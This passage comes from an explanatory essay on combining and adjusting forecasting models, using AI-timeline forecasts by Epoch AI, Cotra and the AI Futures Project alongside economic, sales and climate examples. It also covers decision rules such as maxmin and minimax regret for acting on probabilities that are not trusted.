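A pool can improve its forecasts by giving a small weight to a poor model. In an example from Geweke and Amisano's later paper, model A forecasts well most of the time but gives a probability below 0.1% to outcomes that happen about 5% of the time. Model B covers those outcomes but puts a quarter of its probability on events that almost never happen. After 100 observations, Bayesian model averaging gives B a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. The best pool gives B a weight of 9%, which closes almost nine-tenths of the gap in log score between model A and the true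 process.

This matters for events that AI forecasting models leave out. A model in which AI progress stalls for years would have fitted the record since 2019 badly, so Bayesian model averaging would have given it almost no weight. A pool might keep it, but only if the data already included something like a stall. Past data can't show either method that an unprecedented event deserves more weight.

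Stacking also handles near-duplicates better. When Yao and colleagues added more copies of the curve centred on 4, Bayesian model averaging gave that curve more weight because each copy had its own starting probability, and the averaged forecasts got worse. Stacking was unaffected, apart from rounding error, because a copy adds no forecast that the pool couldn't already make.

If a pool of two models scores better than either one alone, that is evidence that neither is true. Geweke and Amisano prove that some model outside the pool must score at least as well as the best pool, and generally better. A large gain from averaging is therefore a reason to look for a missing model.

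### Equal weights

The simplest option is to give every model the same weight. The table shows the average log scores from the study of the US economy, where scores closer to zero are better:

| Forecast | 1966–2010 | 1985–2007 | 2008–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with three common factors behind many economic series | −6.11 | −4.81 | −9.06 |
| Model of decisions by households and firms | −6.19 | −4.76 | −8.92 |
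| Statistical model using each series' recent values | −6.29 | −4.48 | −8.95 |
| Pool with the best weights in hindsight | −5.80 | −4.39 | −8.65 |
| Pool with equal weights | −5.80 | −4.49 | −8.66 |

Over the whole period, equal weights did almost exactly as well as the best possible weights. Bayesian model averaging had put nearly all the weight on the common-factor model by the early 1970s, but that model had the worst score of the three from 1985 to 2007. The purely statistical model, which had the worst score overall, scored best in those years.

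In the financial crisis and its aftermath (last column), the best pool still beat the best single model, but every score fell by more than four points. On average, the equal-weight pool gave the outcomes in this period less than a sixtieth of the probability density it had given those in the calm years. All three models gave the crisis a low probability, so changing their weights made little difference.

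Many other studies have found that equal weights do as well as estimated ones or better, a result economists call the forecast combination puzzle. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, says that most explanations attribute the puzzle to errors in estimating the weights. If the best weights are close to equal, the possible gain from estimating them is small, and a forecaster with little data can easily lose more by mistaking luck for skill. Structural breaks add to the problem because weights estimated before a break may not suit the process that follows. The review also cites a counterexample by Hendry and Clements, in which a model that added nothing before a shift in the mean became the best one afterwards.

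Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle partly to the methods studies usually use. Forecasters normally fit each model first and estimate the weights afterwards, which makes it hard to detect a difference between weighting schemes with standard tests. In their simulations, when the best weight was 25% and a forecaster used 50%, the test detected the difference less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000 observations. They show that estimating the models and weights together, where feasible, removes the puzzle.

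Recent results on equal weighting are mixed. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trained a neural network to combine two families of forecasting model, and the network beat their equal-weight average in only about 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset. In *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025), equal weights did worse than most other methods. That paper forecasts when something will happen, as AI timelines do, but weather forecasters can estimate their weights from past seasons. Equal weights seem a sensible default when data are scarce or a break is likely, and both are true of AI.

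### Weights in AI forecasts

Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so nobody can score models on the dates they gave for it. The only evidence about the date itself is that it hasn't happened yet, and this barely changes the models' weights. If two models start with equal weights, and one gave a 10% chance of arrival by now while the other gave 2%, Bayes' rule changes the weights only to 48% and 52%. Scores on intermediate quantities such as time horizons don't settle which model has the right date either, so in practice people choose the weights by judgement.

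Cotra took a weighted average of the six biological anchors, giving most of the weight to the three based on brain-sized neural networks with different effective horizons. The next table shows when effective compute would reach the centre of each anchor's range, first at the growth rate Cotra assumed and then at the rate Epoch AI later measured. The calculation assumes constant growth and ignores Cotra's ceiling on spending.

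| Anchor | Operations required | Date at 2.5-fold growth a year | Date at 10.7-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 10³² | 2037 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2044 | 2032 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁷ | 2050 | 2035 |

Any weighted average of these three dates is 2037 or later with Cotra's growth rate, but with the measured rate the latest of the three is 2035. Averaging the anchors did not reduce this error because they all used the same growth forecast.

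Epoch AI averaged entire models in a review of published timelines. Eight staff members weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions and methods were to be essentially accurate. Epoch AI rescaled each person's weights to add up to one, then averaged them across the staff members.

| Model | Average weight | Arrival by 2030 | Arrival by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 50% | 8% | 47% |
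| Semi-informative priors (how long researchers have tried and failed) | 28% | 6% | 11% |
| Phase transitions (how often the economy has moved to a faster kind of growth) | 16% | 3% | 8% |
| Insights (how many major discoveries remain) | 3% | 4% | 8% |
| Whole brain emulation (when people could scan and simulate a brain) | 3% | 1% | 25% |

Applying the weights to these figures gives 6% by 2030 and 29% by 2050. (The review reports 8% and 27% because it averaged smooth curves fitted to each forecast.) Individual staff members' weights on biological anchors ranged from 14% to 83%, and their weights give 2050 figures between 16% and 41%. For 2030, the same people's weights give between 5% and 7%. This range is narrow because all five models had low figures for that year, so it doesn't show that the estimate was reliable.

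Epoch AI justifies the average by multiplying the probability that each model's assumptions hold by the probability of arrival if they do, then adding up the results. This is valid if exactly one set of assumptions is true, which is the M-closed case again. Rescaling the weights to add up to 100% hides any doubt about the whole list. Someone who thinks there is only a 40% chance that any of the five models is accurate ends up with the same total weight as someone who is sure that one of them is. The missing 60% belongs to the catch-all hypothesis and needs its own forecast.

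For forecasts that people made by judgement, the review instead takes the geometric mean of the odds, because these people had already considered all the evidence they knew of. This rule raises each forecast's odds to the power of its weight, then multiplies the results together. Applying it to the models would lower their 2050 figure from 29% to 24%. Epoch AI warns that its combined timelines depend even more on the choice of rule than on the weights.

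Near-duplicate models are a bigger danger in this field than the choice between those rules, because many timeline models borrow from Cotra's. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to Cotra's biological anchors model, at 47% by 2050, and semi-informative priors, at 11%. The average is 29%. Adding two models that copy Cotra's compute requirement and also give 47% raises the average to 38%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new. *Forecast combinations* describes one solution, which is to group similar forecasts, average within each group and then weight the groups. Here, giving the two groups equal weight would bring the average back to 29%.

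### What agreement among models shows

The AI Futures Project's revised model has three ways of setting the compute requirement for an Automated Coder. Each of the group's forecasters chose their own weights for the three, and the model mixes the results.

| Method | What it extrapolates | What the forecaster has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Length of task that AI completes | The horizon an Automated Coder would have |
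| Coding uplift | How much AI speeds up programmers | Today's uplift and how fast it is growing |
| Revenue | Yearly revenue of the leading AI company | The revenue that company would have when an Automated Coder arrives |

AI Futures gives the most weight to coding uplift, its preferred method. A few months earlier, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had treated the time-horizon trend as the best single piece of evidence. The group had good reasons for changing its mind, but it had not checked the methods' forecasts against an actual arrival date.

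The models' inputs are judgements too. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expect this to slow soon and use five- to sevenfold as their central estimates of current growth. If an Automated Coder required a hundredfold rise in revenue, that rise would take two years at tenfold growth and almost three at fivefold. In the spring, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every three and a half months, that change alone brings the date forward by five or six months.

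The three methods give similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck that they had produced "basically the same answer, independently", and became slightly more confident in the forecast. He added that he had guessed the parameters without working out what dates they implied.

How much confidence this should add depends on how much information the methods share. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) study this question in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* for groups of people who each give a probability. Suppose two forecasters start at 50% and both move to 70%. If they relied on entirely separate evidence, multiplying their odds, 7 to 3 each, gives a combined forecast of about 84%. If they read the same report, the combined forecast should stay at 70%.

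The AI Futures Project's methods use separate measurements. METR times people on tasks, Anthropic surveys its staff about their productivity, and revenue depends on what customers choose to pay for. A flaw in METR's task suite would not affect revenue, so the methods' agreement makes it less likely that a mistake in one measurement has badly distorted the result.

But all three methods set only the compute requirement, which the same simulation then turns into a date. The three forecasts therefore share its projections for chips, spending and researchers, its use of effective compute to represent ability, and its assumption that data improve in step with algorithms. They also all assume that no government slows development, and they leave out any sudden jump from a new training method.

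They also extrapolate the recent progress of the same few companies. Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, mentions a rumour that progress in 2026 has been temporarily fast because companies had a backlog of improvements to pretraining (the first and largest stage of training). If so, time horizons, uplift and revenue may all have risen unusually quickly, and all three methods would give dates that are too early.

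Finally, the same person chose the parameters for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried to set the parameters before looking at the results, but Lifland saw the simplified uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters. Someone who finds current AI systems impressive will probably estimate a high uplift today and a low required horizon, and both choices make the forecast date earlier.

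Suppose each of three methods typically misses by two years. If their errors are unrelated, any two methods will typically differ by about 2.8 years, and the average of all three will miss by about 1.2. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, two methods will differ by only about 1.3 years, but the average will still miss by about 1.9. Methods that share most of their errors will therefore usually agree closely, as the Bank of England and outside forecasters did before the inflation surge.

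Kokotajlo's inference is reasonable for the compute requirement, which the three methods estimate in partly separate ways. It is weak for the date, which also depends on everything in the shared simulation. His small adjustment seems about right.

Kokotajlo also compares reality with the *AI 2027* scenario. Progress has run at about 75% of the scenario's pace, which would put an Automated Coder in mid-2027. A pace of 60% would put it in early 2028. This check doesn't use the simulation, but it relies on a scenario he helped write and assumes that the remaining steps will keep the same pace relative to that scenario.

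Sarma and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a wider range of methods. They think the signal is stronger because expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates, though they stress that all these methods have serious limitations. The methods differ from each other more than the AI Futures Project's three do, but they aren't independent either, because bettors and experts can read the models. For example, Epoch AI's list of judgement-based forecasts included Cotra's personal timeline, which came from an updated version of her own model, and a forecast by Karnofsky, who drew on several of the models in the same review.

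### The range an average cannot leave

Averaging probability distributions also affects how wide a forecast is, because the variance of the result is the average variance of the models plus the variance of their central dates. Three models with standard deviations of two years, centred on 2028, 2031 and 2034, combine into a forecast with a standard deviation of 3.2 years. If all three are centred on 2031, the combined standard deviation is still two years. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) points out that the average is too wide if each model's own ranges are already reliable. AI forecasting models are more likely to have ranges that are too narrow, but averaging widens the forecast only where the models disagree, so it does not account for an omission they all share.

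A weighted average of the models' probabilities cannot fall outside the range of those probabilities. If every model's probability of arrival by the end of 2030 is between 60% and 70%, the average will be too, whether the weights come from Bayes' rule, stacking or a guess. In Epoch AI's review, the models gave between 1% and 8% for 2030 and the judgement-based forecasts gave between 12% and 29%, so no weighting of the models could have reached even the lowest judgement-based forecast.

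Some methods can produce a forecast outside the models' range by pushing the average towards 0% or 100% to allow for separate evidence. If the models give 60% to 70%, this would raise the forecast, which is the wrong direction for someone who suspects they all omit a possible delay. That forecaster needs to add a model that includes the delay, or reserve some probability for the whole list being wrong. If the models average 65%, reserving 15% and using a fallback of 5% a year from 2027 for that share lowers the forecast to 58%. Lowering it to 50% would take a reserve of about a third.

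## Adjusting a model's output by judgement

A forecaster who thinks every available model omits something can also apply an override, which is a change to a model's result made by judgement, for reasons the model does not contain. The probabilities after any overrides are the forecaster's all-things-considered forecast. Overrides can bring in facts that no model includes, but they also bring in the forecaster's hopes and habits.

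### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic case for overriding a model in 1954. In his example, a sociologist has an equation that uses a professor's age, subject and introversion to predict whether he will go to the cinema tonight, and it gives a 90% probability. The sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick with 90%.

Meehl was still wary of overrides, because he had compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. In 1989, he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust reviewed the later research and concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula see too many broken-leg exceptions and make more wrong corrections than right ones.

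Laboratory experiments have had similar results. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) describes studies in which people adjusted statistical forecasts even though they had no extra information, apparently because they saw patterns in random noise. In one experiment, they kept making adjustments while a display showed them that these were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

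The broken leg is a good reason for an override because it is certain, its effect is large and obvious, and the equation can't already include it. A blockade of Taiwan that had already begun would be a similar case for a model that extrapolates AI progress. A forecaster's impression that the latest AI systems are disappointing would not be, because the impression may be wrong and the trend already includes earlier disappointments.

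### When companies adjust sales forecasts

The best evidence comes from companies that forecast sales of thousands of products. Software produces a first forecast, and staff then change some figures because they know about a promotion, a price change or the weather. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of them, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction.

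The 2006 paper, an earlier version of the study, breaks down the results for three manufacturers and a retailer. Here the typical error is the median error as a percentage of actual sales. "Small" and "large" adjustments are those below and above the median size.

| Adjustment | Typical error before | Typical error after | Small ones in the right direction | Large ones in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
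| Manufacturers, upward | 20.2% | 17.6% | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 20.7% | 15.7% | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, upward | 21.2% | 43.2% | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, downward | 25.0% | 20.9% | 77% | 82% |

The retailer's staff doubled the typical error when they raised a forecast, partly because they confused forecasting sales with deciding how much stock to hold. The manufacturers' upward adjustments reduced the median error, but a few very bad ones raised the mean error from 29% to 40%.

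The manufacturers' staff seem to have been too optimistic about their own products. Fildes and colleagues found that when staff adjusted a forecast upward straight after an adjustment in the wrong direction, they were wrong again 43% of the time. If they had been right about what would happen and wrong only about when, the later adjustment should usually have been right. When staff had bad news to take into account, they usually adjusted in the right direction, but often by too little.

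Fildes and colleagues tested a ban on small adjustments by cancelling the smaller half of the adjustments in data they had held back, and concluded that a ban was unlikely to help companies. Small downward adjustments were mostly right, and large upward ones did the most damage. Halving every adjustment worked better for upward changes, cutting the retailer's typical error from 42% to 31%, but it raised the error for the retailer's downward changes from 19% to 23%.

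AI forecasters can't copy these corrections, because nobody has a comparable record of which way their overrides tend to err. The sales staff had an obvious reason to hope for high numbers, but AI forecasters' motives could bias them in either direction. A forecaster who has warned in public that powerful AI is near may be reluctant to move a date later, while one who fears looking foolish may be too eager to move it.

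### A fixed discount and a documented one

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has applied an override as a general rule. Its 2013 report gave a range of modelled warming by the end of the century for each emissions scenario. For the highest scenario, the middle 90% of model results ran from 2.6 to 4.8°C. The IPCC called this range only "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66%, to allow for uncertainties that the models did not capture.

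The discount allows up to a 34% chance that warming falls outside the range, compared with 10% in the models. If the probabilities follow a bell curve and "likely" means exactly 66%, the 90% range would be about 1.7 times as wide, from 1.8 to 5.6°C. The rule doesn't depend on anyone's mood, which protects it from the habit of seeing broken-leg exceptions. But it doesn't indicate whether the missing probability belongs above or below the range, which a planner deciding how high to build a sea wall needs to know. For its 2021 report, the IPCC combined the models with observed warming and other evidence, which allowed it to call its new temperature ranges "very likely".

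Banks made more specific overrides during the COVID-19 pandemic. An international accounting standard requires many banks to set money aside for expected loan losses, which they estimate with models based on past defaults. In 2020 economies shrank faster than at any time in the data, so the models predicted a wave of defaults. But governments were paying wages and guaranteeing loans, and banks were letting borrowers postpone payments. The past relation between slumps and defaults no longer held, so banks changed the models' figures by hand.

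Banks called these changes post-model adjustments, and large banks listed the main ones in their accounts with amounts and reasons. British regulators have since said that banks should document why they need each adjustment, have someone independent review the important ones, and plan how to fix the model's weaknesses so that they can remove the adjustments.

Government support was a real broken-leg case, because everyone could see it and the models had no variable for it. The size of its effect was still a guess. UK banks released billions of pounds of provisions in 2021 because the defaults they had prepared for had not happened.

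### Overrides in AI forecasts

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind the *AI 2027* scenario, gave raw and adjusted figures side by side. It predicted when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. It used two models. One extended the trend in METR's time horizons. The other, which Lifland preferred, started from the date when AI would reach top scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks and added time for abilities the benchmark doesn't test. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch gave their own figures for the second model.

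| Forecaster | Median, time-horizon model | Median, benchmark model | Median after override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | – | 2032 | 2033 |

Every override moved the date later. Lifland's median went from December 2028 in the preferred model to 2030 after he adjusted it. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives his reasons. He put some weight on the possibility that the model rested on confused thinking, used a poor framework or missed factors. He also gave weight to other models and rules of thumb, which mostly pointed to later dates.

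Lifland was relying on the general tendency of new, complicated models to contain mistakes. He had not learned a particular fact that the model lacked, so these aren't broken-leg reasons. His argument is reasonable because models often fail, but it needs evidence about how often they fail and in which direction.

The override may also have counted some of the same doubt twice. The benchmark model already included a gap for unknown obstacles, which Lifland put at five and a half months and FutureSearch at nearly 15. That gap covered abilities nobody had listed, and the override covered faults in the model itself, but general unease about the unknown could easily lead a forecaster to add both.

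Lifland made a second override in December 2025, moving the new AI Futures Model's median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because of a possible shortage of data. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, he wanted to allow less for unknown mistakes than before because the group had tested the new model better. The total shift was still about a year and a half, similar to the first, but it lengthened the remaining wait by about a third instead of two-fifths. The 90th percentile moved much further than the median, from 2062 to 2085.

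Lifland's median date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. An override therefore has to apply to a particular output, since general distrust of a model doesn't determine which way each of its dates should move.

### Was the first override right?

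In December 2025, Lifland wrote that he was glad to have made the adjustment, because 2030 now looked more accurate than December 2028.

This verdict is based on comparing one forecast with a later one, since no superhuman coder had arrived. Later forecasts can change too. By August 2026, Kokotajlo's estimates implied that an Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone, would arrive in spring 2028. If that is about right, the model's original date of December 2028 may prove more accurate than the adjusted one.

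Lifland's history shows why later opinion is a poor test of an adjustment. In 2021 his median for AGI was 2060, when he was discounting short timelines because he thought people who work on AI safety were biased towards them. By December 2024 his median was 2032. The 2021 discount and the 2025 override both moved the date later, but if a change of mind is enough to show that the override was right, it is also enough to show that the discount was wrong.

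The 2025 override deserves credit on one point that could be checked, Lifland's suspicion that the model contained unknown mistakes. It had a bug in how it filled in the years before full automation of coding. With AI speeding up research 1.1-fold at the start and 8.5-fold at the end, the halfway value should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that this bug made the median about nine months too early. A revision in May 2025, mostly to model diminishing returns to research better, had already moved the benchmark model's median to March 2030. So Lifland was right that the model had faults and that the main ones made its dates too early. It is still an open question whether 2030 was a better forecast of what will actually happen.

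### Recovering what an override implies

In August 2026 Halstead, of the AI Futures Project, thought the model was too confident in giving a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead cut these to 60% and 80%, citing unknown unknowns and the possibility that unreliable or misaligned AI would limit the gains in programmers' speed. Halstead also saw reasons to expect it sooner, as early results suggested that AI was already close to human experts at choosing experiments, and Halstead expected more investment in AI than in December, when the group had last updated the model's input data.

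An override like this amounts to reserving probability for the model failing, but Halstead didn't state how likely failure was or what to expect if it happened. If w is the weight on failure and f is the chance of arrival in that case, then for January 2030

60% = (1 − w) × 70% + w × f

This has many solutions. The table rounds the model's second figure to 90% and shows some pairs that fit both dates.

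| Weight on the model failing | Chance of arrival by January 2030 if it fails | Chance by January 2035 if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One seventh | 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 25% | 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |

No weight below one seventh fits, because the chance of arrival by 2030 would have to be negative. Someone who thinks the model has only a 5% or 10% chance of failing therefore can't justify a cut this large. The 20% weight looks the most natural of these, since its fallback is close to a constant chance of about 6% a year. (The rounding matters a little. If the model's figure for 2035 was 88%, the fallback for that date would be 48% instead of 40%.)

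The rows give the same forecast today but would lead to different forecasts if someone later found an error that made the model worthless. A forecaster who had the 20% weight in mind should then drop to a 20% chance by January 2030, while one who had the 50% weight in mind should drop only to 50%. An override should therefore state both numbers.

Halstead came closer to this when adjusting the time from an Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts. Real research has more steps than the model includes, and one of the missing steps might prevent a very fast transition. Halstead gave each simulation a 25% chance of including such a step, which made the transition last at least six months. Anyone who finds 25% too high can change it and rerun the simulations.

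### Judgement inside the model

Publishing raw and adjusted figures separates the override from the model, but the raw figures can still mix judgement with data. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, showed this in a critique of the *AI 2027* timelines model in June 2025.

Much of the critique concerned a curve to which Lifland and Jurkovic had given 40% to 45% of the probability. Time horizons on this curve double after four and a half months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

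4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whether it starts at 15 minutes or a billionth of a second. The 10% figure strongly affected the result, but the first version of the model treated it as known exactly. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, and they fit almost equally well. By 2030, one had reached an infinite horizon, while the other was still at a few months.

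Another objection concerned the benchmark. The write-up fitted a curve to past scores, and the curve put top scores between early 2026 and early 2027. In the simulation, Lifland had replaced that result with his own 80% range, from September 2025 to January 2031. The write-up did list this range in a table, as titotal later acknowledged, but a reader could easily have thought the simulation used the fitted curve. A graph the group had shared to illustrate the forecast also didn't come from the model.

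titotal's conclusion was that a complicated model needs either strong theoretical reasons or a good match with data, and that this one had neither. With so few data points, adding parameters mostly gives the modeller more freedom to choose the answer.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They conceded that the graph was unrepresentative, withdrew one of their arguments for accelerating growth, and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They defended the use of judgement, arguing that no data yet exist for some of the factors that matter most and that leaving those factors out would also be a judgement. titotal had shown that an unconstrained fit to the benchmark data levelled off near the scores AI had already reached. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought it made no sense to take such a fit seriously when known solutions scored about twice as high. They considered their model the least bad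 one available, and argued that publishing it had allowed people like titotal to criticise it.

At first they also said the critique would not move their overall median much. Lifland later edited the reply to say it plausibly would. By July 2025 his median for AGI had moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

Nobody can forecast when a superhuman coder will arrive without guessing some of the inputs, and titotal offered no better model. That is a reason to publish the forecasters' model, but it is little help in deciding how much to trust it. When a commenter complained that the parameters seemed chosen to support the forecasters' intuitions, Lifland said he had tried to avoid this but had probably done it to some extent.

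The newer model also depends on judgement. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, Lifland said he now puts about 90% on accelerating growth in time horizons, up from 45% in the original model. To set the rate of acceleration, he first wrote down how hard he thought various jumps in task length were, without looking at the rate they implied. Fixing the inputs before running the model is a sensible precaution because it makes it harder for a forecaster who dislikes the model's date to change an input until the date looks right. Readers would not see that change, whereas they would see the forecaster override the date.

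### Keeping a record

A forecaster who overrides a model should write down the reason, direction, size and expiry date at the time, and publish the forecast both with and without the change. For Halstead's cut, a record might look like this, with the weight and expiry date added for illustration:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Raw forecast | 70% by January 2030, 90% by January 2035 |
| Reason | Unknown unknowns; unreliable or misaligned AI may hold back progress |
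| Direction | Later |
| Size | 20% weight on a fallback of 20% and 40% |
| Adjusted forecast | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Expiry | The next revision of the model, or August 2027 if that comes first |

The reason given for an adjustment should name the fact missing from the model or, if there isn't one, the failure rate that justifies doubting the model. Free-form notes may not be enough. Three of the companies that Fildes and colleagues studied had software with space for notes, but their staff couldn't use those notes to explain past adjustments. The researchers suggest making people choose from a standard list of reasons, which might discourage adjustments based on weak information. Listing each cause separately also makes it easier to notice when two adjustments account for the same cause.

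An expiry date stops old overrides from piling up, as they did at the Bank of England before the Bernanke review. If the AI Futures Project adds data shortages to its model, Lifland should drop the part of his override that allowed for them. He can tell how much to remove only if he has recorded how much each reason contributed to the override.

Scoring the two forecasts separately shows whether the override helped. One common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an Automated Coder arrives by January 2030, the raw 70% forecast scores 0.09 and the adjusted 60% forecast scores 0.16. If it doesn't, they score 0.49 and 0.36. The override improves the expected score only if the true probability is below 65%.

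One outcome can't settle that. If 60% is exactly right, the override gains an average of 0.01 per forecast, but luck moves the difference by about ten times as much. A forecaster would need nearly 400 independent forecasts of this kind before the gain stood out from chance by two standard errors. Fildes and colleagues had more than 12,000 adjusted sales forecasts.

AI forecasters can get some of this practice from quantities that resolve sooner, such as next quarter's time horizons, benchmark scores or company revenue. A forecaster might override a model's predictions for 30 of these and pick the right direction 21 times. Coin-flipping would do that well only about 2% of the time, provided the 30 are reasonably independent. That record wouldn't show that the forecaster's override for 2035 is right, but a forecaster who picked the right direction only 15 times would have good reason not to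 adjust the model's output.

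## Choosing what to do when the probabilities are not trusted

A government may have to act on a forecast it doesn't trust, however carefully forecasters have adjusted it. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance that advanced AI comes early, say within five years, and nobody knows how far off that figure might be. The government can prepare now, by hiring experts, building laboratories to test AI systems and drawing up emergency plans, or it can wait. These illustrative payoffs measure how bad each outcome is, with 0 as the best:

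| | AI comes early | AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | −30 | −10 |
| Wait | −100 | 0 |

The standard rule is to choose the option with the higher expected value, which is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. At 10%, preparing has an expected value of −12 and waiting −10, so by this rule the government should wait. If p is the probability that AI comes early, preparing is worth −10 − 20p and waiting −100p, so preparing is better once p exceeds 12.5%. The model's 10% is only 2.5 percentage points below that, and AI forecasts have often been wrong by much more.

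### Ellsberg's urn

Ambiguity is uncertainty that a decision-maker cannot or will not express as a single probability. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg devised a thought experiment to show that ambiguity affects people's choices. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) describes a version with an urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions.

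When a bet pays $10 for drawing a winning colour, many people would rather bet on black than on red, and would also rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". Each time they choose the bet whose odds they know. No single set of probabilities can justify both choices. The first choice implies that black is more likely than red. Yellow adds the same probability to both bets in the second choice, so preferring "red or yellow" implies that red is more likely than black.

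Some economists conclude that people are making a mistake. Others think the choices are reasonable and have designed decision rules that allow them.

### Acting on the worst case in a range

The best-known of these rules is maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989. The decision-maker keeps a whole set C of probability distributions, and values each option f by its lowest expected payoff:

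V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

Here u converts outcomes into payoffs, and E_P is the average under distribution P. In Ellsberg's urn, the probability of red could be anything from zero to two-thirds. The worst-case average payoff is zero for a bet on red, $3.33 for black, $3.33 for "black or yellow", and $6.67 for "red or yellow". A maxmin rule therefore leads to choosing black over red and "red or yellow" over "black or yellow", a pair of choices that no single set of probabilities can produce.

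Suppose the government thinks the chance of early AI is between 5% and 30%. Both options do worst at 30%, where preparing is worth −16 and waiting is worth −30, so it prepares.

A less pessimistic rule gives weight a to the worst case and the rest to the best case. In the best case, where the probability is 5%, preparing is worth −11 and waiting is worth −5. The weighted averages are −11 − 5a for preparing and −5 − 25a for waiting, so preparing is better if the worst case gets more than 30% of the weight.

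In this decision, both rules amount to choosing one probability from the range, because early AI is the worse outcome whichever option the government chooses. Maxmin uses 30%, and a mixture with 30% weight on the worst case uses 12.5%, the break-even point. In Ellsberg's urn, the worst case depends on the bet, so no single probability can replace the range.

The smooth ambiguity rule, from 2005, uses the whole range. The decision-maker gives each model m a weight μ(m), works out an option's expected payoff under each, and averages the results after passing them through a curve φ:

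V(f) = Σ μ(m) × φ(E_m[u(f)])

If φ bends downwards, bad results count for more than they would in an ordinary average, so the rule penalises options whose value varies a lot between models. Suppose the government gives 80% weight to a model in which early AI has a 5% chance and 20% to one in which it has a 30% chance. The average chance is still 10%. With a simple φ that squares each expected loss, preparing scores 0.8 × 11² + 0.2 × 16² = 148 and waiting scores 0.8 × 5² + 0.2 × 30² = 200. These scores are equivalent to guaranteed losses of 12.2 and 14.1, so the government prepares.

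### A penalty for leaving the model

These rules take for granted that the right probabilities are somewhere in the set. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a rule for someone who has one model and fears it is misspecified. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, write it as

V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + λ × R(p‖q) }

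Here q is the model's distribution and p is any alternative. R is the relative entropy, Σ p × ln(p/q), which measures how far p is from q. The rule can be understood as a game against an opponent who chooses p to hurt the decision-maker, but faces a penalty that grows as p moves further from q. A low λ makes this penalty small, and so represents a strong fear that the model is misspecified.

With λ at 100, the opponent would raise the chance of early AI from 10% to 23% if the government waits. The expected payoff is then −23.2, and adding the opponent's penalty of 7.3 gives waiting a value of −15.9. If the government prepares, early AI does less damage, so the opponent raises the chance only to 12%, and preparing has a value of −12.2. The government therefore prepares, as it would for any λ below about 240.

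Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues extend this to several models by measuring the distance from p to the nearest model. If the government fears that even its range of 5% to 30% is wrong and sets λ to 100, preparing is worth −16.4 and waiting −41.6. According to *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), the founding works on ambiguity mostly did not separate doubt about which model is right from doubt about whether any model is right.

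The weak point is λ. Ghirri and colleagues, who applied this rule to climate policy, call the choice "delicate" because sensible values depend on the scale of the payoffs. If the government multiplied every payoff in the table by ten, it would need a λ of 1,000 to get the same advice. Ghirri and colleagues tried a wide range of values instead of defending one. (They put λ in the denominator, so in their paper a high value means more fear.)

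### Regret and good-enough outcomes

Other rules compare options by how badly each could turn out. An option's regret is how far its payoff falls short of the best option's payoff in the same circumstances. If AI comes early, a government that waited has a regret of 70, and if AI comes late, one that prepared has a regret of 10. Under the minimax regret rule, the government chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, so it prepares, and it needs no probabilities to make that choice.

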